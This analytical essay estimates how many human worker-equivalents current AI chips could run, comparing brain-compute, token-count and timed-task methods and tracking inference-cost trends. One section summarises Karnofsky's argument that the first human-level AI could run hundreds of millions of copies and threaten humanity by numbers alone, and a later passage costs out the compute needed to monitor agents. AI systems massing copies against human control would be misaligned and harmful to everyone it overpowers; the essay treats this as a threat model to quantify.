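Some of the highest estimates are of the computing needed to copy a brain, which an AI system does not have to do to perform work such as drafting contracts. Carlsmith cites work from 2008 by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a coarse model of groups of neurons, to 10^43, for the random behaviour of single molecules. At a workshop on copying brains in software, most participants seemed to expect a figure between 10^18 and 10^25. If the figure were 10^25, all the AI chips in the world could not run one brain.

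Running a language model can take far less computing power than a human brain is estimated to use. On Epoch AI's range of FLOP per token, and at about 20 tokens a second, one conversation with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, would use 2 × 10^12 to 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is 80 to 500 times less than Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. Epoch AI therefore estimates that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million AI workers when it counts tokens, but only about 100,000 when it divides OpenAI's computing power by the figure for a brain. The comparison with a brain applies only to work that the models can do. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) also thinks that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of AI systems with goals and personalities.

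Part of the brain's computing serves the body, and an office job does not need all of that part. But nobody can simply subtract it, because the brain mixes its functions. In mice, for example, the same neurons in the visual cortex represent both pictures and the animal's movements. Even if half of the brain's computing served the body, leaving it out would only double the estimated number of AI workers.

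*Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, multiplies its estimates by three to allow for the hours people spend on sleep and leisure. A chip stock equivalent to 9.6 million brains could then do the work of about 29 million people, or 3% of the world's knowledge workers.

The choice of numerical precision has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed. At 16-bit precision, the total would be 16 million brains instead of 32 million. At 4-bit precision, it would be between 32 and 64 million, because newer chips such as the GB200 would double their speed but the H100 has no 4-bit mode. Nobody knows which precision a human-level system would need.

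Memory could change the answer much more. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to use all its processing power, though he acknowledges that this is often untrue. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, could not store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Those weights would fill 125,000 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. If every H100-equivalent had that much memory, the 2025 stock could hold only 128 such brains, even though it has enough processing power for 32 million. This limit affects today's AI models much less, because they are far smaller and many users share one copy.

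### Why harder work may need more

A defender of the claim can reply that today's models use little computing because they leave the hardest parts of many jobs to people. A job that lasts for weeks may take much more computing than a series of short answers. *Counting AGIs* argues that the first systems to match human professionals may rely partly on long reasoning, and it considers cases in which they need 10 to 10,000 times as many tokens as a person. If matching one person took the output of 100 GPT-5 conversations, it would require 2 × 10^14 to 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is close to the figure for a brain.

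Long jobs also need more memory. At 1 gigabyte for every 32,000 tokens, a worker that kept a million tokens of its history in memory would need about 31 gigabytes. A group of chips with 2,000 gigabytes of memory has room for about 1,330 shorter conversations with DeepSeek R1, but could hold only 42 of these workers.

People also learn as they work, whereas a typical model's weights stay fixed once training ends. The extra computation for continual learning might be manageable, since gradient descent only about doubles the computation needed to run a network. Batching is a greater difficulty because it depends on every request using the same weights. If each AI worker changed all its weights as it learned, each would need its own copy of the model, and the efficiency gained by sharing one copy would be lost. Developers could avoid most of this loss by storing only a small set of changes for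 each worker, or by combining what all the workers learn into one shared model. The computing capacity needed for continual learning will therefore depend on which method works.

Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be nearly as efficient as possible at some tasks, and to use most of its resources on them. Carlsmith did not investigate this idea. If Christiano is right, AI systems would need about as much computation as the brain uses for those tasks, whatever that amount is, even if they can do most office work with far less.

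### Karnofsky's argument about copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used similar figures in 2022 to reach almost the opposite conclusion. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI system would have enough computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He wanted to show that such systems could be dangerous because of their numbers, even if none was more intelligent than a person.

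The argument depends on training taking vastly more computation than running the finished system. Karnofsky assumed 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP/s for each copy:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

This is equivalent to about 300 million copies each running for a year, compared with about 5 billion people of working age in the world.

Karnofsky took the framework from *Bio Anchors*, a report by Ajeya Cotra that drew on Carlsmith's work. He assumed that an AI system able to do anything a person working remotely could do would arrive around 2036, and that running it would take a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training compute was about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036, but well below the middle of her range for what might be needed. He wrote that her central assumptions would give a later date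 and even more copies of the system.

The developer would also have to stop training or double its hardware. The chips would have to be as productive when running copies as when training, and often they are not.

The number of copies and the brain calculation are compatible because they describe different amounts of hardware. Training runs often last about 100 days, and doing 10^30 FLOP in that time takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s. That is equivalent to 58 million H100s at full utilisation, more than three times the number running at the end of 2025. Karnofsky's argument is therefore of little use for estimating how many AI workers today's chips can support, but it is relevant to the growth version of the claim. If he is right, a shortage of chips could delay human-level AI but would not keep it rare once it arrived.

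*Counting AGIs* describes how Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the same reasoning to GPT-4. He estimated that OpenAI trained the model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, an average of 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, the same hardware could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies each writing 10 tokens a second.

Davidson expected the number of copies to rise with each generation of models. If developers make a model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much data, training takes 100 times as much computation, but running the model takes ten times as much per token. The hardware that trained the new model could therefore run ten times as many copies of it. This depends on developers scaling up the model and its data together. If the computation needed to run a model rose in proportion to the computation needed to train it, the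 number of copies would not grow.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Karnofsky's figure is 2,000 times larger and would take nearly five more years to reach at the same rate of growth. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Karnofsky's formula gives about 1.6 million copies running for a year with Grok 4's training computation and 10^13 FLOP/s per copy, which is near the top of the range for a GPT-5 conversation.

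The spread of reasoning models makes Karnofsky's ratio less certain. As *Counting AGIs* points out, a developer who gets more ability from long reasoning may reach human level with a smaller training run, but each copy then needs more compute to run. If a system took 10^28 FLOP to train and each copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the training compute could run only about 300,000 copies for a year, a thousandth of Karnofsky's number. Human-level AI could then arrive earlier than he assumed but still be scarce at first.

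## Estimates from tokens and timed tasks

The brain comparison is a guess at how much computing a worker should need. A more direct method takes the number of tokens that current AI models produce in a day and divides it by the number they need to do one person's daily work. Both numbers are rough, but they come from working systems, and they give much higher estimates of the number of AI workers than the brain comparison does.

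### How many tokens OpenAI produces

Epoch AI made the best-documented estimate of this kind in October 2025, for OpenAI and its model GPT-5. It estimated the daily number of tokens in two ways.

The first route starts from hardware. Using press reports, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 800,000 to 1.4 million, and that about 480,000 of them ran inference. At full speed, those chips could do about 8 × 10^25 8-bit operations a day. Epoch AI's utilisation range of 5% to 30% brings this down to around 10^25 FLOP. It assumed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, at two FLOP per parameter:

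10^25 FLOP a day ÷ 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token = about 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day

The second method starts from usage. ChatGPT sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI expected about 4 billion a day by September. It assumed that each message averages 4,000 tokens and that software developers who pay to use the model in their own products add another quarter to the token count, which gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

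The 4,000 tokens per message is the weakest number in the second route, because the result is directly proportional to it. Epoch AI is somewhat reassured by Google's total of 980 trillion tokens processed in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. But the two totals may not be comparable, because Google's published totals very likely include input tokens as well as output tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). If Google's models processed eight input tokens for each output token, they generated under 4 trillion tokens a day.

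### How many tokens make a day's work

Epoch AI first converted tokens to workers using the speed of human thought, which it put at 380 words a minute. Over eight hours, that is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This treats one token from GPT-5 as equal to one token of human thought, which is often wrong. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take.

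The other conversion uses tests by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR has human experts and AI agents attempt the same software tasks, such as debugging a program, and rates each task by how long it takes an expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this time is a measure of difficulty. An agent that completes a two-hour task is usually several times faster than the expert.

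METR's tasks therefore give an exchange rate between tokens and human labour. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so eight hours of work would take 0.8 to 8 million:

19 trillion ÷ 0.8 million = 24 million workers

19 trillion ÷ 8 million = 2.4 million workers

Epoch AI combined the two conversions and estimated a median of 7 million worker-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median implies that a day's work takes 2.7 million tokens, which is close to the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale. The timed tasks therefore evidently influenced the median more than thinking speed did. They are also the better guide, because they relate tokens to finished work.

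An output of 19 trillion tokens a day equals 220 million a second, enough for 2.2 million AI sessions that each write 100 tokens a second. Each session would do the work of about three people, mainly because it runs day and night. The 7 million is therefore the number of people whose work the sessions would do, not the number of separate AI systems.

Epoch AI contrasts its estimate of 7 million workers with the brain method's estimate of about 100,000 for the same hardware. It describes the gap as "500×", but the correct ratio is 70. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million, and the article's abstract refers to "tens of millions" of workers, so both may be left over from an earlier version. Even 70 is too high for a fair comparison, because the brain estimate is based on simulated brains that run 24 hours a day, while the token estimate is based on people who work eight. If the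 brains also worked eight hours, the same chips could support about 350,000 of them, and the gap would shrink to 20-fold. This adjusted brain estimate is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, 400,000.

OpenAI's capacity has since grown. With the later estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for December 2025 and the same inference share, the calculation gives about 11 million workers.

### Two estimates for the whole world

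caseymilkweed used METR's tasks too, but converted them through prices. In METR's study, about $80 of model use at the developers' prices did the equivalent of 13 hours of human labour, or about $6 for each hour. Amazon's cloud service charged roughly twice that for an hour on an H100. Hence the post's figure of half an H100-hour per hour of expert work, which led to its estimate that the world's chips could match about 1% of knowledge workers.

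Prices are an imperfect substitute for chip time because the token price and the H100 price both include profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models. In that case, only $3 of the $6 charged for an hour of work pays for computing, and the work takes a quarter of an H100-hour. If using an H100 costs $6 an hour instead of $12, the estimate returns to half an H100-hour. The $6 charge for an hour of work is plausible, since the tokens GPT-5 used on a one-hour task would cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million. But both figures come from METR's tasks, so this is not independent confirmation.

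The post probably undercounts the chips. It assumes Nvidia had about 90% of the market, so it uses Nvidia's 4 million H100-equivalents as the world total. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts Nvidia's share at just over 60%, because Google and Amazon supply so many of their own chips. If that share also held at the end of 2024, the world had up to 6.7 million H100-equivalents.

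The estimate that 01.me published in March 2026 uses no timed tasks. It defines a digital employee as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, and asks how many of these the world's chips can run. It starts with 6 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200 and assigns 60% of them, or 3.6 million, to inference. A server with eight chips produces 3,000 tokens a second at its peak. The estimate halves this to leave spare capacity for busy periods, so each server supports 15 employees:

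3.6 million chips ÷ 8 per server × 15 employees = 6.8 million employees

01.me checked this result against revenue and electricity supply. AI companies' combined revenue of about $90 billion a year would pay for 5 to 9 million such employees at the prices of leading models, but revenue measures how much customers buy, which could be far below what the chips can produce. At 650 watts per employee, the 10 gigawatts available for running language models would support 15.4 million, more than twice the number from the chip count, so 01.me concludes that chips are scarcer than power.

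A better explanation is that 01.me's figure of 6 million chips in stock is probably too low. Fifteen employees at 650 watts each use 9.75 kilowatts per server, so 10 gigawatts would run about 8.2 million inference chips, not 3.6 million. That is consistent with Epoch AI's count of 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, 60% of which is 7.2 to 9.6 million. The two counts are comparable because an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100.

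### The three estimates on one footing

The three published results, 7 million, 8 million and 6.8 million, are close only by coincidence. Epoch AI's number is for OpenAI alone, while the other two are for the world. Epoch AI also compares 24 hours of machine output with an eight-hour working day, whereas caseymilkweed and 01.me count how many people the chips could match at any one moment. Multiplying the caseymilkweed and 01.me results by three adjusts for this difference. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) also allows for weekends, which makes the multiplier 4.2.

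| Estimate | Chips running inference | Published result | Eight-hour workers, with chips running all day | Workers per inference chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, OpenAI, 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million | 7 million | 15 |
| caseymilkweed, world, end of 2024 | 4 million | 8 million | 24 million | 6 |
| 01.me, world, early 2026 | 3.6 million | 6.8 million | 20 million | 5.6 |

On this basis, the estimates differ by less than a factor of three per chip. Epoch AI and 01.me use similar figures for a day's work: 01.me's 100 tokens a second for eight hours comes to 2.9 million tokens, and Epoch AI's figures imply 2.7 million. Almost all of the gap comes from the chip speeds they use. Epoch AI's figures imply about 460 tokens a second for each H100-equivalent, while 01.me assumes about 190 on average. Both are well below the 1,850 per chip that DeepSeek's service reached in 2025, when it sent each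 user only 20 to 22 tokens a second.

caseymilkweed's lower figure comes from a larger allowance of computing for each worker. Eight hours of work at half an H100-hour each takes four H100-hours. At Epoch AI's implied speed, a chip would write 6.6 million tokens in that time, which is towards the top of the METR range.

The estimates differ more in their chip counts. If 16 million chips were running and 60% did inference, 01.me's method would give 54 million eight-hour workers instead of 20 million.

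01.me also suggests that a digital employee can be 10 to 100 times as productive as a person at writing code and documents, which would raise its estimate from 6.8 million to between 68 and 680 million. METR's tasks don't support a multiplier that large. At GPT-5's rates, 2.9 million tokens would cover between a third of a day and three and a half days of work. For operating ordinary desktop software, 01.me puts agents at or below human speed because they take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

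### From OpenAI to the world's chips

Epoch AI's result can be scaled up from OpenAI to the world. Seven million workers on 480,000 chips is about 15 per chip. If half of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 did inference equally well, they could support about 120 million worker-equivalents, or 12% of the world's knowledge workers. Each step rests on an assumption, and changing one at a time moves the result a long way:

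| Assumption | Value | Basis | Result with another value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running | 16 million | Epoch AI's sales count, with a one-quarter lag | 90 million workers if 12 million were running |
| Share doing inference | 50% | Assumed; OpenAI's estimated share is 44% | 60 million if 25% |
| Output per chip | 40 million tokens a day | Estimated traffic at OpenAI | 50 million at 01.me's rate |
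| Tokens per day's work | 2.7 million | Mostly METR's software tasks | 40 million at 8 million tokens; 400 million at 0.8 million |
| Timing of work | Even over 24 hours | Assumed | 40 million if all work fell in the same eight hours |

Scaling the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval in the same way gives a range from about 7 million to 5 billion. This range is too wide to determine whether the world's chips could match 1% of knowledge workers or all of them. The central figure is still useful because the other two estimates, applied to 8 million inference chips, are also in the tens of millions, at 48 million and 45 million.

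Most of the 120 million workers could not run immediately, because owners use many of the chips for other things. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If each company gave 44% of its compute to inference, together they could run about 21 to 32 million workers, but only by taking the chips away from ChatGPT's users and other customers. About 33 million H100-equivalents were probably running in September 2026. The same scaling gives roughly 250 million workers worldwide for that month, assuming a task still needs the same number of tokens.

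The amount of text an AI worker has to keep in context matters as much as any factor in the table. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how fast the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model about as capable as GPT-5. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the time needed for arithmetic and for reading memory, then adjusted the estimates to match 111 real test runs. The last column below shows a day's output divided by 2.7 million tokens, assuming that all the chips run inference.

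| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output of all the chips | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion tokens a second | 640 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion tokens a second | 190 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million tokens a second | 16 million |

Coding agents read about 25,000 tokens per request on average, so the middle row is the most relevant to them. If half the chips run inference, that row gives about 95 million workers from less than half of the world's computing power. This is somewhat higher than the estimate scaled up from OpenAI, but of the same order of magnitude.

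The bottom row is a reason for caution about agents that work on one project for hours. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate relied partly on the length of chat messages, but *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic on commercial services. Fifteen workers per chip may therefore be too many for agents on the same hardware. However, the estimate of 16 million is probably too low, because Epoch AI's model processes all the text afresh for every request. In the agent sessions behind that paper's benchmark, servers could reuse more than 95% of the text from the cache. The chips still have to read that cache from memory for each new token, so long sessions still take a lot of chip time.

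Newer chips handle such sessions far better than their peak speed suggests. NVIDIA reports results from a benchmark that measures how many coding agents a system can support at once. An H200 supported 1.4 agents and a GB300 supported 57.5, a 41-fold difference, though the closely related GB200 counts as only 2.53 H100-equivalents. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the benchmark includes only periods when every agent has been active for at least 30 seconds, which keeps start-up from distorting the result. If each agent did one person's work at human speed and ran all day, it would cover three eight-hour shifts, giving about 4 workers per H200 and 170 per GB300. The first number is close to the estimates from caseymilkweed and 01.me. The second suggests that a fleet of mostly new chips could support many more workers than its H100-equivalents imply, although NVIDIA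 sells both chips and has an interest in showing a large improvement.

A small trial provides a check based on finished tasks instead of tokens. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) reports how researchers at imec, a Belgian chip research institute, gave 64 real coding tasks to several models. One was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With 16 sessions at once, the median task took 26 minutes, which implies about 37 attempts an hour. The model solved 62.5% of the tasks, or about 23 an hour. If each task would have taken a person an hour, the server did the work of 23 people at any moment, or 69 eight-hour workers over a full day. That is almost 9 workers per chip, or 3 to 4 per H100-equivalent. The one-hour figure is an assumption, and harder tasks would raise the result. Large commercial services should also do better than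 a single server because they can fill much bigger batches.

### What a worker-equivalent leaves out

These numbers apply only to work that AI can already do. Epoch AI's 7 million worker-equivalents could not take over the jobs of 7 million people, because almost every job includes tasks that the models fail at however many tokens they use. The calculation also applies a conversion rate from software to law, accounting and everything else. And it treats a working day as eight separate one-hour tasks, though a day-long project may need more tokens because the agent has to keep track of earlier steps.

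Even for software the rate is imprecise. METR lacks reliable human times for some tasks and uses experts' estimates instead.

Failed attempts use computing too. The token counts are for tasks the model can do, but operators rarely know in advance which attempts will succeed. In aistack's trial, the leading commercial model solved 40 of the 64 tasks. If failures used as many tokens as successes, each solved task would take 1.6 times as many tokens as the successful run, and the 120 million workers would become 75 million. At the difficulty where METR expects a model to succeed half the time, the number would fall to 60 million. Operators could reduce the loss by stopping hopeless attempts early or by sending agents only the tasks they usually complete.

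People also have to check AI work for failures. If a person spent ten minutes checking each hour's worth of AI work, supervising 120 million worker-equivalents would take 20 million people full time. The ten-minute figure is invented, but the calculation shows that human attention could run short before chips do, especially in work where checking a result takes nearly as long as producing it.

Finally, demand is uneven, because customers who use AI agents alongside their own staff want most of the work done during office hours. Some chips will therefore stand idle at night, though customers in different time zones partly even out the demand, and agents can leave jobs such as testing software until the quiet hours. 01.me halves its estimate to allow for busy periods. Halving Epoch AI's figure as well would reduce it too much, because the usage data behind it is a daily total that already includes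 OpenAI's quiet hours.

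## Trends in the computing needed for a piece of work

The estimate of 15 AI workers per chip is for one model, GPT-5, running on OpenAI's chips in 2025. The number changes whenever engineers find a way to run a model with less computing or users give agents longer tasks, even if no chips are added.

### How the same site can do more work

Developers can now train small models that match the large ones of a few years earlier. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters. In price data from Epoch AI, it cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. By September 2024, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters scored 64% and cost $0.08. The price fell 750-fold while the parameter count fell only about 55-fold, so cheaper chips, better serving and lower margins must explain the rest. One way to make a small model this good is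 distillation, or training it to imitate a larger model's answers and reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) expects a limit to how small such models can get, because models below some size probably can't be capable general agents. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities.

A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic by using only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token, so each token takes about 64 billion FLOP instead of 2 trillion. The saving in memory is much smaller, because the chips must still store all the parameters and a busy server reads nearly all of them at each step.

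Storing a model's weights at lower precision reduces the memory they fill and the time chips take to read them. Kimi's weights would fill 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each but fill only 500 at 4 bits. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read the 4-bit version in 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 3.5 for the 16-bit version. Developers can't keep halving the precision for long, because two more halvings would leave one bit per weight.

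Agents benefit most from reusing stored results. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens to its history, and the model reads the whole history at every step. The final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.55 million tokens in total. If the server keeps the stored results (the KV cache) between steps, it has to compute results only for the new tokens. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) lists one small OpenAI model at $0.75 per million fresh input tokens and $0.075 per million cached ones. At those prices, the reading costs $1.91 without the cache and $0.26 with it.

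Batching has improved too. A server first processes each user's prompt, which mainly takes arithmetic, and then writes the reply, which mainly takes memory reads. Operators can overlap the two, so the chips work on new prompts while they wait for memory. In Epoch AI's idealised model of a GB200 rack, a batch of 870 users takes about 2.2 seconds if the stages run one after the other and 1.3 seconds if they overlap. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, adds a further gain of 1.6 to 2 times. Most big providers probably use this method already, in which case they can't gain from it again.

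Finally, an operator can replace the chips. NVIDIA reports that, on a benchmark of coding agents, its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. The result depends on the whole system, including its software and the links between chips. According to Forkast, the GB300 ran about 26 times as many agents per megawatt as a server with AMD's MI355X chips. However, the benchmark's organisers set up the AMD server themselves, and AMD might have tuned it better.

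### The price of a fixed benchmark score

Researchers can estimate the combined effect of these savings by tracking the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score.

Epoch AI's older series found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, but it counts only the price per token. A reasoning model may have a low price per token and still be expensive to use because it generates so many tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price at the time. They then fitted a price trend, holding the score constant, to models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones.

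| Series | Period | Fixed level of performance | Annual fall in price | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token | Three years to early 2025 | GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions | 40-fold | 9- to 900-fold across six benchmarks |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price per benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | Score on PhD-level science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 (90% interval) |
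| Same | Same | Score on competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Same | Same | Score on software repairs | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result is the closest to paid work but has the weakest support, since it rests on 13 prices and its interval includes no fall in prices. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were poor value for money, all three rates of decline were lower, at 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest, so they fell fastest for abilities that had recently been rare.

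A comparison of two OpenAI models shows why price per token can mislead in either direction. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell about threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Since token use fell by a factor of 8.6, the price of each token must have nearly tripled.

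### How much of the saving frees up chips

A company can cut its price by accepting less profit, without changing how much work the chips do. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for GPT models. If so, prices could halve with no technical progress.

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes by looking at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The price of a fixed science score fell 4.6-fold a year among open-weight models and 5.3-fold among all models, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to shrinking margins. They then divide by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware:

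science questions: 5.3 ≈ 1.15 (margins) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms)

competition mathematics: 11.7 ≈ 2.5 (margins) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (algorithms)

"Algorithms" here means everything left over, including smaller models, better training and more efficient serving. The split is rough. The intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap heavily, so the margin effect on science questions could be zero. The hardware figure is also debatable because it equates a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar with a 30% fall in cost. Dividing the cost by 1.3 instead would raise the algorithmic factor for science questions from 3.2 to 3.5.

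*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the 3.2-fold rate. It compares this rate with the fall in the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard, which was about 2.7-fold a year for language models and 2.5-fold for image classifiers. Training a model is different from running it, but the similar rates make a much larger algorithmic gain less likely.

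Estimates of the number of AI workers based on a count of H100-equivalents should use the algorithmic rate, because the count already includes the higher peak speed of new chips and a change in margins adds no capacity. caseymilkweed's forecast of 100% of knowledge workers by 2027 assumed that costs would fall tenfold a year. If they fell 3.2-fold a year, the same chips would reach only 10%.

### Why tasks use more computing

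All of these series hold the task fixed, but the tasks people use AI for change over time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of achieving any given score fell. Developers had made the models larger and trained them to reason at greater length. On the science questions, about half of the improvement in scores over time was associated with higher spending per question.

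Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 500 software repairs, with four attempts at each. An average repair took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning problem. Most of these were input tokens, because the agent rereads its history at each step. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 2,000 tokens a step, doubling the steps from 50 to 100 would quadruple the tokens it reads. Even with caching, the cost of reading would more than triple, from $0.26 to $0.89.

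Some of this computing is wasted. When the same agent tried the same repair four times, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many, on average, as the run that used the fewest, and success stopped improving well before the highest level of token use. In the runs that used more tokens, the agent more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Models also tended to use more tokens on repairs that none of them could solve, apparently because they could not detect when to stop.

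Higher success rates are also expensive. On the coding tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026), the cheapest of the best-value models cost about $0.35 per attempt and succeeded 15% of the time. Two stronger models cost $1.15 and $1.90 per attempt, and succeeded 35% and 40% of the time. The cost per solved task therefore rises from about $2.30 to $3.30 to $4.75. Moving from the second model to the third adds $75 for every 100 tasks and solves five more, or $15 for each extra success.

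Trying a task several times multiplies the cost. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research tasks and scored each model by the best of its three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.790, at about $90 per attempt, so a user would pay about $270 for all three and would still need some way to pick the best. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per attempt. Both costs leave out discounts for cached text, which would lower them. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) points out that a cheaper model may need more attempts, more time or more human review to get a good result, which can make it poor value.

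Monitoring agents' behaviour also takes computing. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI put the computing needed to monitor its models at roughly 20% of that used for the inference being monitored, with large differences between workloads. If every AI worker needed that much monitoring, chips that could run 120 million unmonitored workers would run 100 million monitored ones.

Part of the growth in computing per task comes from choices that users could reverse if chips became scarce. On one group of engineering tasks in *PhysDesignBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.417 at $32.98 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 at $4.59. A user on a fixed budget could accept a score about 4% lower and attempt about seven times as many tasks. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer whose 100 coding agents cost about $13,000 each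 in one month. With a more economical set-up, they would have cost about $3,000 each.

### What OpenAI measured among its researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how quickly computing per person can grow when a company has little reason to limit it. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than humans worked.

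In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, the technology investor Tunguz (2026) put the median researcher's spending at $14 a day in late March and concluded that a 40-fold rise in spending had bought "three times the work-hours".

That conclusion compares a growth figure with a ratio at a single date. The median researcher's usage grew 40-fold over about five months, whereas 3.1 was the ratio of agent time to human time across the whole organisation in mid-August. OpenAI's text does not give the late-March ratio needed to calculate how much agent time grew, but that ratio was below 1, so agent time per human workday must have more than tripled. If the March ratio was a hypothetical 0.1, the growth was 31-fold, and most of the apparent drop in value for money disappears.

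The 40-fold figure is uncertain. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as showing about $50 a day by April, and growth from there to $600 would be only 12-fold. Spending stayed at around $150 to $165 a day from June into July, then climbed steeply to $600. Willison guesses that the climb began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase reflects a more expensive model rather than more hours of agent work. The figure also doesn't measure OpenAI's own costs, because outside prices include a profit margin.

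Hours of agent time also don't measure how much work is finished. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, although success rates generally rose between January and July. The heaviest users probably account for much of the organisation's total. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June, the company's daily users at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day across many agents at once.

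Epoch AI finds that the value of the researchers' usage has recently been doubling about every month. A year at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000, which is more growth than new chips and better algorithms could together supply. The rate therefore has to fall, but it shows that the use of agents can grow faster than efficiency for a while.

### When tokens get cheaper and tasks get longer

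Suppose that the cost of a token falls tenfold while the number of tokens per task rises twentyfold. If the whole fall in cost comes from needing less chip time, the effect on one chip is:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens per task | 1 million | 20 million |
| Cost per task | $10 | $20 |
| Tokens one chip writes in a day | 40 million | 400 million |
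| Tasks one chip completes in a day | 40 | 20 |

The cost of a task doubles, and the same chips complete half as many tasks. If lower margins had accounted for a factor of two in the tenfold price cut, the chip would produce only five times as many tokens as before and complete just ten tasks a day.

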